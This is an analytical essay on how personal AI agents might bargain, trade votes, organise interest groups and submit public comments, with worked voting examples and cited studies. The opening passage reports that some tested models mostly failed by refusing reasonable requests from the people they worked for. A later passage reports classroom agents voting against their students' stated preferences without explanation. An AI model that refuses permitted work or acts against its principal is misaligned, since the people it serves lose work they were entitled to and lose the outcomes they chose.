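A personal agent also faces a conflict between the person it works for and the person it is talking to. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested how 13 models handled this conflict in situations such as a used-car sale, where the buyer presses the seller's agent to reveal the lowest price the seller would take. An agent could fail by revealing the secret, giving in to pressure, or refusing reasonable requests from the person it worked for. Nine models failed in less than a fifth of the tests. Three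 failed in more than half, almost always by refusing reasonable requests.

This excessive refusal is like a cross-pressured voter staying home. An agent has no need to withdraw from a conflict, but some models do anyway. Li and Shi could reduce one kind of failure only by increasing another. Rules that made agents better at keeping secrets also made them refuse more. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, though the results don't make the industry look good.

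This test doesn't give an agent a principal like Maria, who has something to lose on both sides. Neither does *Loyal Agents* (2026), a larger set of 10,298 examples about bargaining, complaints and advice. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class that did let agents trade votes. One student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most without a clear explanation.

### Could agents moderate more than people?

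The best argument for agents is that they could help people learn the other side's reasons. Most Americans dislike arguing about politics, and Mutz thinks they mostly hear opposing views by accident. An agent could talk to opponents all day and report back. Maria's agent might discover that the Protestant workers object to the school funding mainly because their own school would lose its bus, and that they would support the measure if the bus stayed. Maria could learn this without an awkward conversation, and the agent could show her what the compromise would cost. But an agent that knows how much the workers need the bus could also use that knowledge to threaten them.

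*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) provides some evidence on how much people learn when agents speak for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked 746 people to help divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. People changed their views under all three methods, but less when an agent spoke for them than when they joined the discussion themselves. Most preferred to take part directly, though they liked having their own agent better than leaving everything to a single AI.

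So delegation seems to lose some of the learning that makes discussion valuable. An agent that explained the other side's case in detail might restore some of that learning, and researchers could test this by giving such explanations to a randomly chosen half of the participants. They would also need to check that the explanations were accurate, because an agent that relied on stereotypes could make its principal more hostile.

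Competition between agents may be a greater obstacle. When Anthis and colleagues had agents for simulated people write general policy statements, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity. Dividing a budget was harder, because more money for one priority meant less for another. In nearly 6,000 of these discussions, agents instructed to be less cooperative or to write longer messages had more influence on the result. People who notice this will tell their agents to be stubborn, and anyone whose agent remains moderate will get less of what they want.

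## Can agents build a majority by trading votes across issues?

Maria the baker would accept a tax she dislikes to get school funding she values more. Two voters can make a similar trade if each votes the other's way on the issue they care less about. An agent good at such logrolling could win a vote even when most people disagree with its owner on the issue. Enough of these agents might build a majority in a society that seems too divided to have one.

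Ordinary voters have had little chance to trade votes, for reasons Buchanan and Tullock gave in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. A citizen voting in a referendum doesn't know when another question worth trading over will come up, and knows too few other voters for trading to be worth the effort. Agents could track upcoming votes and approach millions of people, but the secret ballot would still make their trades hard to enforce, so trading would probably work first in legislatures.

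### A coalition of minorities

Suppose the three members of a town council vote on a bypass and a stadium. Rosa wants both. Omar wants the stadium but not the bypass, which would run past his house. Lena wants the bypass but not the stadium, which would stand next to her house. The table shows how much each member would gain or lose.

| | Bypass | Stadium | Both | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
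| Rosa | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Omar | –3 | +1 | –2 | 0 |
| Lena | +1 | –3 | –2 | 0 |

If the council votes on each project separately, both pass by two votes to one, and Omar and Lena are worse off than if the town had built nothing. They can prevent this by trading votes. Omar votes against the stadium, Lena votes against the bypass, and both projects fail.

The economist Anthony Downs called such an alliance a "coalition of minorities" in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Omar and Lena disagree about both projects, but each is in the minority on the one that matters more to them. Downs was thinking of elections. If a government sided with the majority on every issue, an opposition party might still beat it by siding with the minority on every issue.

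The trade makes Omar and Lena better off by 2 each and Rosa worse off by 2, so the three gain 2 in total. If Rosa had valued each project at 3, the three would have lost 2 in total, but Omar and Lena would still have made the same trade, because nothing in it requires them to consider her.

### How many voters the coalition needs

Miller worked out when a coalition of minorities has enough votes, assuming that nobody's opinion on one issue depends on how the other turns out. In the cross-cutting society of a hundred voters, the 36 Catholic workers are in the majority on both the tax and the schools, so they have no reason to help defeat the two measures. The 16 Protestant owners are in the minority on both and will always help. The other 48 are mixed voters, in the majority on one issue and the minority on the other. A mixed voter gains from the trade only if they care more about the issue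 where they are in the minority.

The coalition can therefore win if the voters who are in the minority on both issues, together with the mixed voters who care more about their minority issue, make up more than half of the electorate. In symbols, the condition is

(q₁q₂ + r) + F(p₁q₂ + q₁p₂ − 2r) > 0.5

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of voters who hold the majority position on each issue, q₁ and q₂ are the shares who hold the minority position, and F is the share of mixed voters who care more about their minority issue. The number r measures reinforcement. It is zero if opinions on the two issues are unrelated, and positive if people who side with the majority on one issue tend to side with it on the other. Raising r by 0.01 moves 2 percent of the electorate out of the mixed group, half of them into the group that wins both votes and half into the group that loses both.

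If both majority positions have 60 percent support, the condition becomes

F > (0.34 − r) / (0.48 − 2r)

| r | Voters who win both, out of 100 | Mixed voters | Voters who lose both | Share of mixed voters the coalition must exceed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| –0.16 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 0 | 36 | 48 | 16 | 71% |
| 0.10 | 46 | 28 | 26 | 86% |
| 0.14 | 50 | 20 | 30 | impossible |
| 0.24 | 60 | 0 | 40 | impossible |

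The cross-cutting society has an r of zero, so 35 of its 48 mixed voters would have to join the 16 Protestant owners to form a majority. The reinforcing society has an r of 0.24 and no mixed voters to recruit. The coalition is also harder to form when the majority positions are more popular. If opinions on the two issues are unrelated, it needs about 60 percent of the mixed voters when each majority position has 55 percent support, and about 98 percent when each has 70 percent. At 71 percent support, no such coalition is possible.

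These figures complicate the pluralists' case. A society with cross-cutting cleavages has no ready-made majority, because fewer people are on the same side of everything. But it also has more mixed voters, and somebody can assemble a majority from them by bargaining. Whether such a majority threatens anyone depends on the issues. The same kind of vote trade that defeats a tax and a subsidy could also repeal two laws that protect people's rights, if most people mildly support each law and a minority deeply resents it.

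The usual measures of cross-cutting do not reliably show where a coalition of minorities can form. The political scientist Tse-min Lin found in 1991 that less cross-cutting sometimes made such a coalition easier to form. Miller traced this to Rae and Taylor's index, which does not distinguish positive from negative values of r. The societies in the table with r values of –0.16 and 0.14 both score 0.323 on that index, but a coalition of minorities is easier to form in the first than in any other society in the table and impossible to form in the second.

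Agents can find mixed voters, but that does not change which issue those voters care about more. If priorities were random, about half of the mixed voters would care more about their minority issue, which is never enough to build a majority. In practice, priorities are often lopsided. For example, people who live beside a planned bypass feel more strongly about it than people who would drive on it.

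Agents could also search many more combinations of issues than a human politician can. Ten issues make 1,013 possible packages of two or more, and twenty make over a million. Miller expects very large packages to fail, because most people are in the majority on most of the issues in them. But the more issues there are, the more likely some smaller package will work.

### Would such a majority last?

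Omar and Lena's alliance is easy to break. Rosa can offer to support the bypass alone, which Lena prefers to approving neither project. That leaves Omar at –3, so he offers Rosa his vote for the stadium. The council is then back to approving both projects, which gives Omar and Lena a reason to trade again.

This is a majority cycle, and several writers in the 1970s argued that logrolling always involves one. Bernholz (1973), in *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, was among the first. If a majority prefers the package to the results of separate votes, we can trace the cycle by starting from the package and switching one issue at a time back to the position that most people favor. A majority supports each switch, and the last one restores the results of the separate votes, which the package beats. Koehler, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, went further and argued that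 trading and cycles require exactly the same preferences.

In *Cycles and Social Choice*, the political scientist Thomas Schwartz treats the packaging of issues as an important source of instability and concludes that there would be no political parties without cycles. If Omar and Lena belonged to a party that could punish Lena for taking Rosa's offer, their alliance might survive. It might also survive without a party if Lena had put down a deposit that she would forfeit by taking the offer.

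The political scientist John Ferejohn denied in 1974 that vote trading and cycles had any logical connection, according to *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020). An example in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) supports him. Five voters decide on two measures, say a library and a swimming pool, and can swap their ballots before the vote.

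| Voter | Library | Pool | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +2 | –1 | +1 |
| 2 | –1 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | –2 | +1 | –1 |
| 4 | +1 | –2 | –1 |
| 5 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

Without trades, both measures pass by three votes to two. If voter 3 agrees to vote against the pool in exchange for voter 4's vote against the library, both measures fail, and two voters have overruled the three who wanted both. This is not a cycle, because "both" beats every other result. If voters 1 and 2 have time to respond, they can restore both measures with their own trade, and then nobody wants to trade again. If the vote takes place first, voters 3 and 4 win.

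Casella and Palfrey prove that with only two measures, trading eventually ends with both minority positions winning if a majority prefers that pair to the original result, and with the original result otherwise. Agents that kept trading would therefore produce a coalition of minorities exactly when Miller's condition holds. The result is less predictable with three or more measures. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, a majority prefers passing all three measures to any other result, but after three trades only one passes.

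They also prove that some sequence of trades always leads to a point where nobody wants to trade further. If only pairs trade, and they swap only the votes needed to change a result, every sequence leads to such a point. Each trader gives up votes on issues that matter less to them and gets votes on issues that matter more, so the trading must eventually stop.

In larger groups, though, a series of trades can lead back to where it began. Suppose there are seven voters and four measures. Four of the voters each gain 2 from a different measure and lose 1 from each of the others, and the remaining three voters want all four measures. Every measure passes by four votes to three, which leaves the four voters at –1 each. They agree to defeat all the measures, which brings them back to zero. Then two of them revive their own measures, which puts them at +1 and the other two at –2. The other two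 then revive theirs, which returns all four voters to –1.

In this model a swap is final, but the people who made it can trade again. The agreement to defeat everything would have lasted if the four had also bound themselves not to trade again. Software that only guarantees that votes are delivered would therefore make bargained majorities easier to form, but not permanent.

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the theory on 85 students in committees of five. The students could see how much money everyone would earn from each result, and could offer a vote on one issue in exchange for a vote on another. They typically made two or three trades in a round. In 76 percent of rounds with two issues and 64 percent of rounds with three, trading stopped at a point where no pair could gain from another swap. In every case where the theory predicted that a voter would gain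 or give up votes on an issue, voters in that position did so on average.

But many of the trades didn't change any result. Students often collected extra votes on the issues they cared about most, perhaps as insurance against what others might do next. They could also see everyone's true preferences on the screen, an advantage agents would seldom have. An agent that has to ask what others want may get false answers. Rosa could pretend to dislike the stadium, then demand Omar's vote on another issue in return for her support.

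### Do the trades help or harm?

Logrolling can get useful things done. Suppose each of five villages wants a bridge that is worth 10 to that village and costs each of the others 1. Every bridge would lose a separate vote four to one, but if the villages support each other's bridges, each village gains a net 6. Buchanan and Tullock had such benefits in mind when they defended vote trading.

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, replied with an example in which three voters decide on six measures and every trade benefits both traders, yet everyone ends up worse off.

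| Measure | Value to voter 1 | Value to voter 2 | Value to voter 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +3 | +2 | –4 |
| B | +3 | –4 | +2 |
| C | +2 | –4 | +3 |
| D | –4 | +2 | +3 |
| E | –4 | +3 | +2 |
| F | +2 | +3 | –4 |

If nobody trades, all six measures pass and each voter gains 2. But voters 2 and 3 can do better by agreeing to defeat A and B, and each of the other pairs can make a similar trade.

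| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 defeat A and B | –4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 also defeat C and D | –2 | 6 | –2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 also defeat E and F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade raises each trader's payoff by 2 and lowers the third voter's by 6. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for a society but that systematic trading can hurt everyone. This is a problem for a society with agents, because they could make trading constant.

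Agents could also bring all three voters together to restore the original result. Casella and Palfrey prove that if any group can form, including the whole electorate, trading never settles on a result that everyone would agree to change. This may give the bargaining view some support, but it doesn't rule out exploitation. Casella and Macé point out that after voters 2 and 3 have defeated A and B, they can also defeat C and F. Only D and E then pass, so voters 2 and 3 gain 5 each and voter 1 loses 8, the worst of the 64 possible results for that voter. Trading stops there because no further trade would benefit everyone involved in it.

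Whoever writes the packages can also harm the voters. Casella and Macé describe a result by the economists Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia, in which three voters each have a favorite project, from which that voter gains 3 and each of the others loses 2. The projects fail if the voters consider them separately, and they also fail as a single package, because every voter would lose 1. But an outsider can cut every project in half and write three bills, each containing half of two projects. Each bill passes because two voters gain 0.5 from it, while the third loses 2. Together the bills enact all three projects, and every voter loses 1. Agents that judged each bill by itself would pass all three, but they could agree to reject them if they compared the bills together.

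Casella and Macé think letting people move their own votes between issues is more promising. If each council member had two votes to use as they liked, Omar could cast both against the bypass and Lena both against the stadium, without having to find or trust each other. Another method is quadratic voting, in which people buy votes at a rising price, so that three votes cost nine times as much as one. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang tested this kind of bidding in a laboratory, and 90 percent of the groups that had experience with it preferred it to majority rule. Both methods let people express strong feelings, though a coalition of minorities could still use them to defeat a majority.

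### Buying votes

Agents may find it simpler to pay for votes than to look for someone with matching priorities. But an ordinary market for votes does not work well, because the value of a vote depends on who holds the others. Suppose a plan is worth 12 to one voter and 10 to another, while a third would lose 30 from it. The third voter needs to buy only one vote to block the plan. Once that sale is certain, the remaining supporter's vote is useless, so that supporter would sell it at almost any price. No price makes the supply of votes equal the demand.

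Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, solved this problem by letting traders choose at random between buying and selling. In their solution, whenever votes are traded, one person ends up with a majority of them and decides the matter alone. With many voters, the result is worse on average than simple majority voting. Casella and Macé add that when a known minority faces a known majority in such a market, the minority wins about half the time in very large electorates, however small it is. Madison's assurance that the majority can vote down a minority faction would no longer hold if votes were for sale.

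Bargaining between leaders causes the opposite problem. *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) found that, given how strongly each side felt, the minority won too rarely when leaders traded for their groups and too often when individuals traded in an open market. Replacing party leaders with personal agents might therefore let minorities win too often.

### A class legislature at Stanford

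*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 class at Stanford's business school in which AI agents could buy and sell votes. Each of thirty undergraduates had an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The instructors gave each agent 100 tokens and had the agents vote on the three shareholder proposals that had most divided the students in a survey.

The agents could make public statements and offer or accept tokens for a vote. Software enforced the deals, so an agent that had sold its vote could not take it back. Each agent could see the full history of the session, the current tally, any offers made to it and the other agents' pending deals. The students watched the public debate on one screen and their own agent's reasoning on another, but could not intervene.

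One of the thirty agents did something close to logrolling. It sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent tokens to influence the two he cared about more. Nobody had told it to trade across issues based on their importance to him. The student thought the agent's strategy was what he would have wanted from a shrewd legislator, and he came first in the class's token rankings. The instructors reasonably acknowledge that the agent's behavior may have been "a random fluke."

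Other agents did much worse. One sold its vote on every proposal. Another voted against all of its student's preferences, failed to make any deals, and gave no clear reason for any of this. The student whose agent changed sides on her most important issue suspected that she had not given it strong enough views to withstand pressure.

Agents often paid others that were already voting the way they wanted. Suppose 18 of the 30 agents support a proposal and 12 oppose it. An opponent has to win over four supporters to defeat it, so paying agents that already oppose it doesn't help.

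Paying an ally can make sense if the ally might otherwise sell to the other side. Casella and Macé report that buyers pay allies for this reason in theoretical vote markets, and in the Stanford chamber a binding deal would have protected an ally's vote from rival offers. But several students noticed during the session that the payments did not seem to be planned this way. People also waste trades. The laboratory committees did, though they still usually reached a point where no pair could gain from another swap.

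The session is weak evidence about what better agents could do. It was a single run with a small model, and the tokens were worth nothing outside the game. The agents also understood their students poorly at the start, and in an earlier test had matched the students' votes only 62 percent of the time. The instructors do not know which design choices mattered, such as the number of proposals or the supply of tokens, and suggest twenty more runs with different settings.

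A more basic problem was that almost none of the agents had information about what their students would give up to win on another issue. Miller's condition depends on this information. An agent that has only its student's yes or no on each issue cannot determine whether the student would gain from joining a coalition of minorities. Even a ranking of the three proposals by importance would have helped. With thirty such rankings, the instructors could have worked out in advance which pairs of minority positions could win, then checked whether the agents found them.

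## Who gains when organizing becomes cheap?

The students in the Stanford class knew which votes were coming, but most citizens never hear about most of the decisions that affect them, because each one affects them too little to be worth following. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake per member will organize, while large groups with little at stake per member usually will not, even if they have more to lose in total. Agents could change this, though they would help some groups much more than others.

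### Ten firms and ten million shoppers

Suppose a tariff gives ten firms $1 million a year each and costs ten million shoppers $1 a year each. Both sides have $10 million a year at stake, and a campaign to keep or repeal the tariff costs $500,000. Any one of the firms would gain by paying for a whole campaign, while a shopper who did so would spend $500,000 to save $1 a year.

In general, a member gains by paying for the campaign alone only if

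F × V > C

where V is the value of success to the whole group, F is the member's share of that value, and C is the cost. A firm's share is one-tenth, so F × V is $1 million. A shopper's share is one ten-millionth, so F × V is $1.

The shoppers could split the cost at five cents each. But a shopper who pays nothing still gets the lower prices, and one missing nickel makes no difference to the campaign. Each shopper therefore does best by letting the others pay, which economists call free-riding, and if they all do this, there is no campaign. Olson thought large groups overcome this only by forcing their members to pay or by offering them something that nonmembers cannot get. Many unions made membership compulsory, and American farm organizations sold their members insurance.

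Madison expected majorities to vote down minority factions, but ten million shoppers will not vote down a tariff they have never heard of. Olson explained why majorities like this often fail to organize. Agents could help the shoppers overcome that difficulty, but they could also create the kind of easily organized majority that Madison feared. The shoppers could repeal the tariff, but they could also pass a special tax of $1 million on each of the ten firms and share the money. Either campaign is worth $1 to each shopper, so whatever makes one practical probably makes the other practical too.

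But Olson's claim about group size is too simple. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that large groups are at a disadvantage only if the cost of a shared good rises with the number of people who enjoy it. Lobbying for a tax break costs about the same whether one company benefits or a thousand do. When the cost is fixed, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who will pay it. If one computer user in a hundred would pay to connect their institution to an international network, an institution with ten users has about a 10 percent chance of being connected. With a hundred users the chance is about 60 percent, and with a thousand it is nearly certain. This fits research on campus protests, in which the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations.

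On this account, the difficulty comes from high costs rather than large numbers, so agents matter more than they would on Olson's account. If agents cut the cost of the shoppers' campaign from $500,000 to $5,000, and one shopper in a million were angry enough to spend that much, about ten people would be willing to pay for all of it. But the firms could also campaign for less, so a cheap campaign might no longer be enough to win.

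### What agents remove and what they leave

Before the shoppers can share any costs, somebody has to find them, tell them about the tariff and collect their nickels. Suppose these tasks now cost $2 per shopper and $500 per firm, but agents could do them for a cent per member.

| | Each firm | Each shopper |
|---|---:|---:|
| At stake | $1,000,000 | $1.00 |
| Left after organizing without agents | $999,500 | –$1.00 |
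| Left after organizing with agents | $999,999.99 | $0.99 |

The firms gain little, because ten firms were never hard to organize. For the shoppers, organizing becomes worthwhile, since each would still be 94 cents better off after paying five cents toward the campaign.

But each shopper would be even better off keeping the five cents. People often contribute to causes out of duty, habit or anger, without working out whether their own contribution matters. A loyal agent told to save its owner money might do that calculation every time and always refuse to contribute. Agents could then make free-riding more common, even though they made organizing easier.

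The free-rider problem is much smaller when a cause needs people's attention instead of their money. If an agent can read a proposal and send a comment with almost no effort or expense, its owner saves little by leaving the work to others. Agents should therefore help large groups most with petitions, comments and votes, and least with strikes, boycotts and lawsuits, where each participant still has to give something up.

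The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Gisela Sin argued in 2003 that some of Olson's conclusions depended on the communication technology of his time. In a group of ten, everyone notices who has not contributed, and the fear of being noticed makes people contribute. Olson thought nobody would notice in a large group. Electronic communication can make each person's contribution visible in a group of any size, and can also make the group cheaper to run. The argument is good in theory, but being noticed matters less among strangers. A shopper who worries about what ten neighbors think may not care whether ten million people disapprove.

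### Conditional pledges

Conditional pledges reduce one risk of contributing. Each shopper could promise ten cents on the condition that at least five million shoppers do the same, and would lose nothing if the campaign never started.

However, a shopper who expects five million others to sign up can still save ten cents by staying out. The same problem appears in small groups. Suppose a streetlight costs $120 and is worth $100 to each of three shopkeepers. Two pledges of $60 are enough to build it, so each shopkeeper would rather let the other two pay. If they cannot agree on who pays, and each is equally likely to pledge, each will pledge about 57 percent of the time, the rate at which pledging and holding out are equally worthwhile. They get the light about 61 percent of the time and gain $33 each on average.

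If all three must pledge $60, as all 20 of the factory's neighbors had to, nobody can free-ride. Each shopkeeper gains $40, although the third $60 is more than the light costs. They would each gain more by splitting the $120 three ways. The economist Friedel Bolle found more generally that if everyone profits from a project, requiring everyone to contribute leaves them all better off than a lower threshold would, despite the unnecessary payments.

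A campaign that needs a pledge from every one of ten million shoppers will almost certainly fail. If one person in a million loses a password or ignores the message, about ten pledges will be missing, and the chance of getting every pledge is less than one in 20,000. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested a cleverer remedy, in which the organizer pays a small bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign misses its target. People who expect the campaign to fail then have a reason to pledge, so it no longer makes sense for everyone to stay out. But somebody has to risk the money for the bonuses, and people who are sure the campaign will succeed still have a reason to stay out.

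The agents' default settings may matter more than any of these incentives. If agents automatically joined pledges whose success would leave their owners better off, few people would change the setting to save ten cents. Whoever chose the defaults would then strongly influence which groups formed.

### The freedom to stay away

Olson himself raised a deeper objection in a paper with the economist Avinash Dixit, *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997). They argued that economists had overlooked part of what it means for an agreement to be voluntary. People first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain with each other. Even perfect bargaining does not include the people who chose not to take part.

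Suppose, using numbers that are not in the paper, that six households would each gain $100 from a drain that costs $250. The households that attend a meeting will build it if their combined gain exceeds the cost, and will split the bill equally.

| Households at the meeting | Each one's share of the cost | Gain to each that attends | Gain to each that stays home |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 or fewer | no drain | $0 | $0 |
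| 3 | $83 | $17 | $100 |
| 4 | $63 | $38 | $100 |
| 5 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| 6 | $42 | $58 | – |

A household that expects three others to attend does better by staying home. If the households cannot agree on who will go, and all are equally likely to attend, each will go about 20 percent of the time. At least three will then attend and build the drain only about 9 percent of the time, even though it would be worth $600 to the six households.

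All six might attend if each believed that the others would refuse to build anything until everyone came. But this requires five households to turn down $50 each and wait for the sixth, which would raise their gains by only $8 each. If another meeting would cost each of them more than $8 in time and trouble, they will build the drain without the sixth household, as it hoped they would. In a large group, one more contributor saves the others almost nothing, so almost any cost of waiting has the same effect. Dixit and Olson's model had outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs ruled out the efficient one. Agents that make bargaining very cheap but not free may therefore not be enough to achieve it.

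Software could help by making a pledge impossible to renegotiate, so that the five households could not go ahead without the sixth. But it would then block the drain even if the sixth had only forgotten to reply.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports a laboratory test of this kind of game. The results fell short of full efficiency, as Dixit and Olson had predicted, but the loss was smaller than the theory implied, especially in larger groups. Letting the players talk beforehand did little to help them form an efficient group. So people free-ride less than the theory assumes, but easier communication alone may not solve the problem.

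Dixit and Olson's solution to the free-rider problem is a kind of coercion. Towns already use it when they tax everyone for a drain. But a majority that can make everyone pay for a drain can also make a minority pay for something that benefits only the majority, so this solution creates the kind of power Madison wanted to restrain.

### Agents for small shareholders

Corporate votes are a good place to look for the benefits of easier participation, because voting takes an investor's attention but no money. Millions of people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have begun letting investors choose from a short list of voting policies, such as one that favors environmental goals or one that follows religious guidelines. In Vanguard's pilot program, only 2 percent of eligible investors made a choice.

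In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving each investor in a fund an AI representative that learns the investor's views from questions or an interview. It would estimate how likely the investor is to support each proposal, explain its votes and accept corrections. Eventually it might predict how the investor would vote if they had studied the proposal properly. The fund would add up these estimates, weighted by how much each person had invested.

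The proposal would probably raise participation far above 2 percent, since investors would only have to answer some questions at the start. Nobody has tried it with a real fund yet, and Fulay and colleagues call for pilot programs. They also warn that representatives might predict some groups' views less accurately than others', or vote alike and reinforce what the majority already thinks.

Better participation would not make small investors equal to large ones. If 900 people have $10,000 each in a fund and one person has $11 million, the 900 have 45 percent of the voting weight however well their agents work. The way the fund casts its votes matters too. It could split them in proportion to its investors' views, or it could cast them all with the majority. Under the second rule, the one large investor, with 55 percent of the money, would control all of the fund's votes.

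### Comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Submitting a public comment also takes little except attention, and organized interests have already made comments easier to produce. In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted on rules to reduce the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (2026), a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, the agency received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." The agency's board, which usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item, rejected the rules seven to five.

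The case looks a lot like the tariff example. The agency expected the rules to save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053, which is less than $60 a year for each of the region's 17 million residents. It also expected them to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The consultant who hired CiviClick is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He would not say who paid for the campaign. But some of the opposition was genuine, since many residents worried about the cost of replacing their appliances.

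Whether AI wrote any of the comments remains in dispute. Alison Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalizing messages. The agency contacted 172 of the people named on the comments, and five replied. Two had sent their comments, and three knew nothing about them. These replies show that some of the 20,000 comments were false, but five are far too few to estimate how many.

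The campaign's effect is also uncertain. The consultant said it "made a massive difference in turning the tide," but he and CiviClick both profit if people believe that. Almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages, a response rate of about one in 25. A campaign that could reach people's agents directly might get a far higher response without persuading anyone new.

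Broad groups can use easy commenting too. In 2026 many scientists opposed new rules for federal grants proposed by the White House Office of Management and Budget. Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* reports that scientific societies launched tools that made commenting easier. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analyzed roughly the first 51,000 comments the government posted. About 94 percent opposed the rule. Only one in eight of the opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign, compared with nearly nine in ten of the supporting comments. Still, scientists have much more at stake than a dollar each, and many already belong to societies that can alert them, so Olson would have expected them to organize more easily than shoppers.

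These figures will be harder to interpret as AI tools spread. Researchers can recognize a form letter because thousands of people send the same text, but software can write a different letter for each person. Even counting comments has proved difficult. Reporters said the grants rule had received 500,000 comments, when the true figure was a little over 164,000. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) had found that anyone who attached a file could claim on the comment form to represent up to 999,999 people, and that the website added this number to the public count. They tested the flaw on another proposal and raised its total from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The government removed the question from the form in September.

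If officials stop trusting comments, the shoppers may lose more than the firms, because an official who ignores a million messages can still meet ten executives in person. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) hope that agents will help people mobilize against corporate and government overreach, but fear that agents will flood public debate until real people abandon it.

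### Which interests get organized

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider studied a real contest of this kind in *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff* (1935). Industries that wanted protection crowded the congressional hearings on the 1930 tariff, while the people who would pay for it seldom appeared. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he extended the criticism to pluralism. He wrote that the flaw in the pluralist heaven is that its chorus "sings with a strong upper-class accent." Business and the well-off had organizations to speak for them, and he estimated that about 90 percent of people could not get into the pressure system.

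AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) argues that agents could correct much of this imbalance if everyone had equal access to them, since poorer and less motivated people now take part less. This is plausible for voting and commenting. If an agent can notice a tariff hearing and prepare a statement, consumers need never go unrepresented there again. But unequal agents could restore the imbalance, and so might differences in experience, even if everybody had the same software. In the simulated budget discussions run by Anthis and colleagues, agents had more influence if they spoke later or stated their principals' wishes in numbers, though exaggerated numbers worked less well than honest ones. A trade association that negotiates every week would soon learn such things, while a household might never find out.

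Diffuse interests were never as helpless as Olson's theory implies. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* discusses *Strength in Numbers*, in which the Harvard business professor Gunnar Trumbull argues that such interests have political power. In 1978, for example, Congress deregulated the airlines partly because politicians saw votes in lower fares, even though most large airlines opposed it. Where politicians or activists already speak for a large group, agents would add less than the tariff example suggests.

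The largest gains may go to middle-sized groups, whose members have enough at stake to act but are too scattered to find each other today. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of ten million could each gain $300 a year from some exemption or subsidy. That would cost the average citizen only 15 cents a year, but a thousand such favors would cost $150. The thousand groups would have five million members in total, so at least half the population would belong to none of them and would only pay. Those people's agents could fight a thousand separate campaigns over 15 cents each, or join a single campaign for a general rule against such favors, worth $150 a year to each person.

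## Will agents divide along lines of wealth and supplier?

People with good agents will do better in all these campaigns, and good agents cost money. If the rich have the best ones, they will win more of the bargains as well as hold more property. Madison called unequal property the most durable source of faction, and unequal agents would add a second division along the same line. A society whose divisions cut across each other could then become one whose divisions reinforce each other, even if nobody changed their religion or opinions.

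### How one advantage lines up other divisions

A hypothetical town has 25 rich Catholics, 25 rich Protestants, 25 poor Catholics and 25 poor Protestants. The rich own the housing, so they gain when rents rise. The town plans to build a Catholic school and charge everyone for it, and residents' agents negotiate over the site.

If all the agents are equally good, the school goes somewhere convenient for most Catholics, and the Protestants pay for something they don't use. If the rich have better agents, rich Catholics get the school in their own neighborhood, too far away for poor Catholics, and rich Protestants sell the town the land at a high price.

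| Group | Higher rents | School, equal agents | School, unequal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Catholics | gain | gain | gain |
| Rich Protestants | gain | lose | gain |
| Poor Catholics | lose | gain | lose |
| Poor Protestants | lose | lose | lose |

Fifty people gain from one decision and lose from the other when agents are equal, but nobody does when agents are unequal. Opinions about Catholic schools still cut across wealth in the unequal case, but gains and losses no longer do.

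The advantage in each dispute can be small if there are many disputes. Suppose every rich household faces a poor one in 101 disputes, all equally important and unrelated.

| Chance that the better agent wins a dispute | Rich households that win most disputes | Poor households that win most disputes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 66% | 34% |
| 55% | 84% | 16% |
| 60% | 98% | 2% |

A 55 to 45 advantage would be hard to notice in one dispute, but over 101 disputes it separates the rich from the poor quite sharply.

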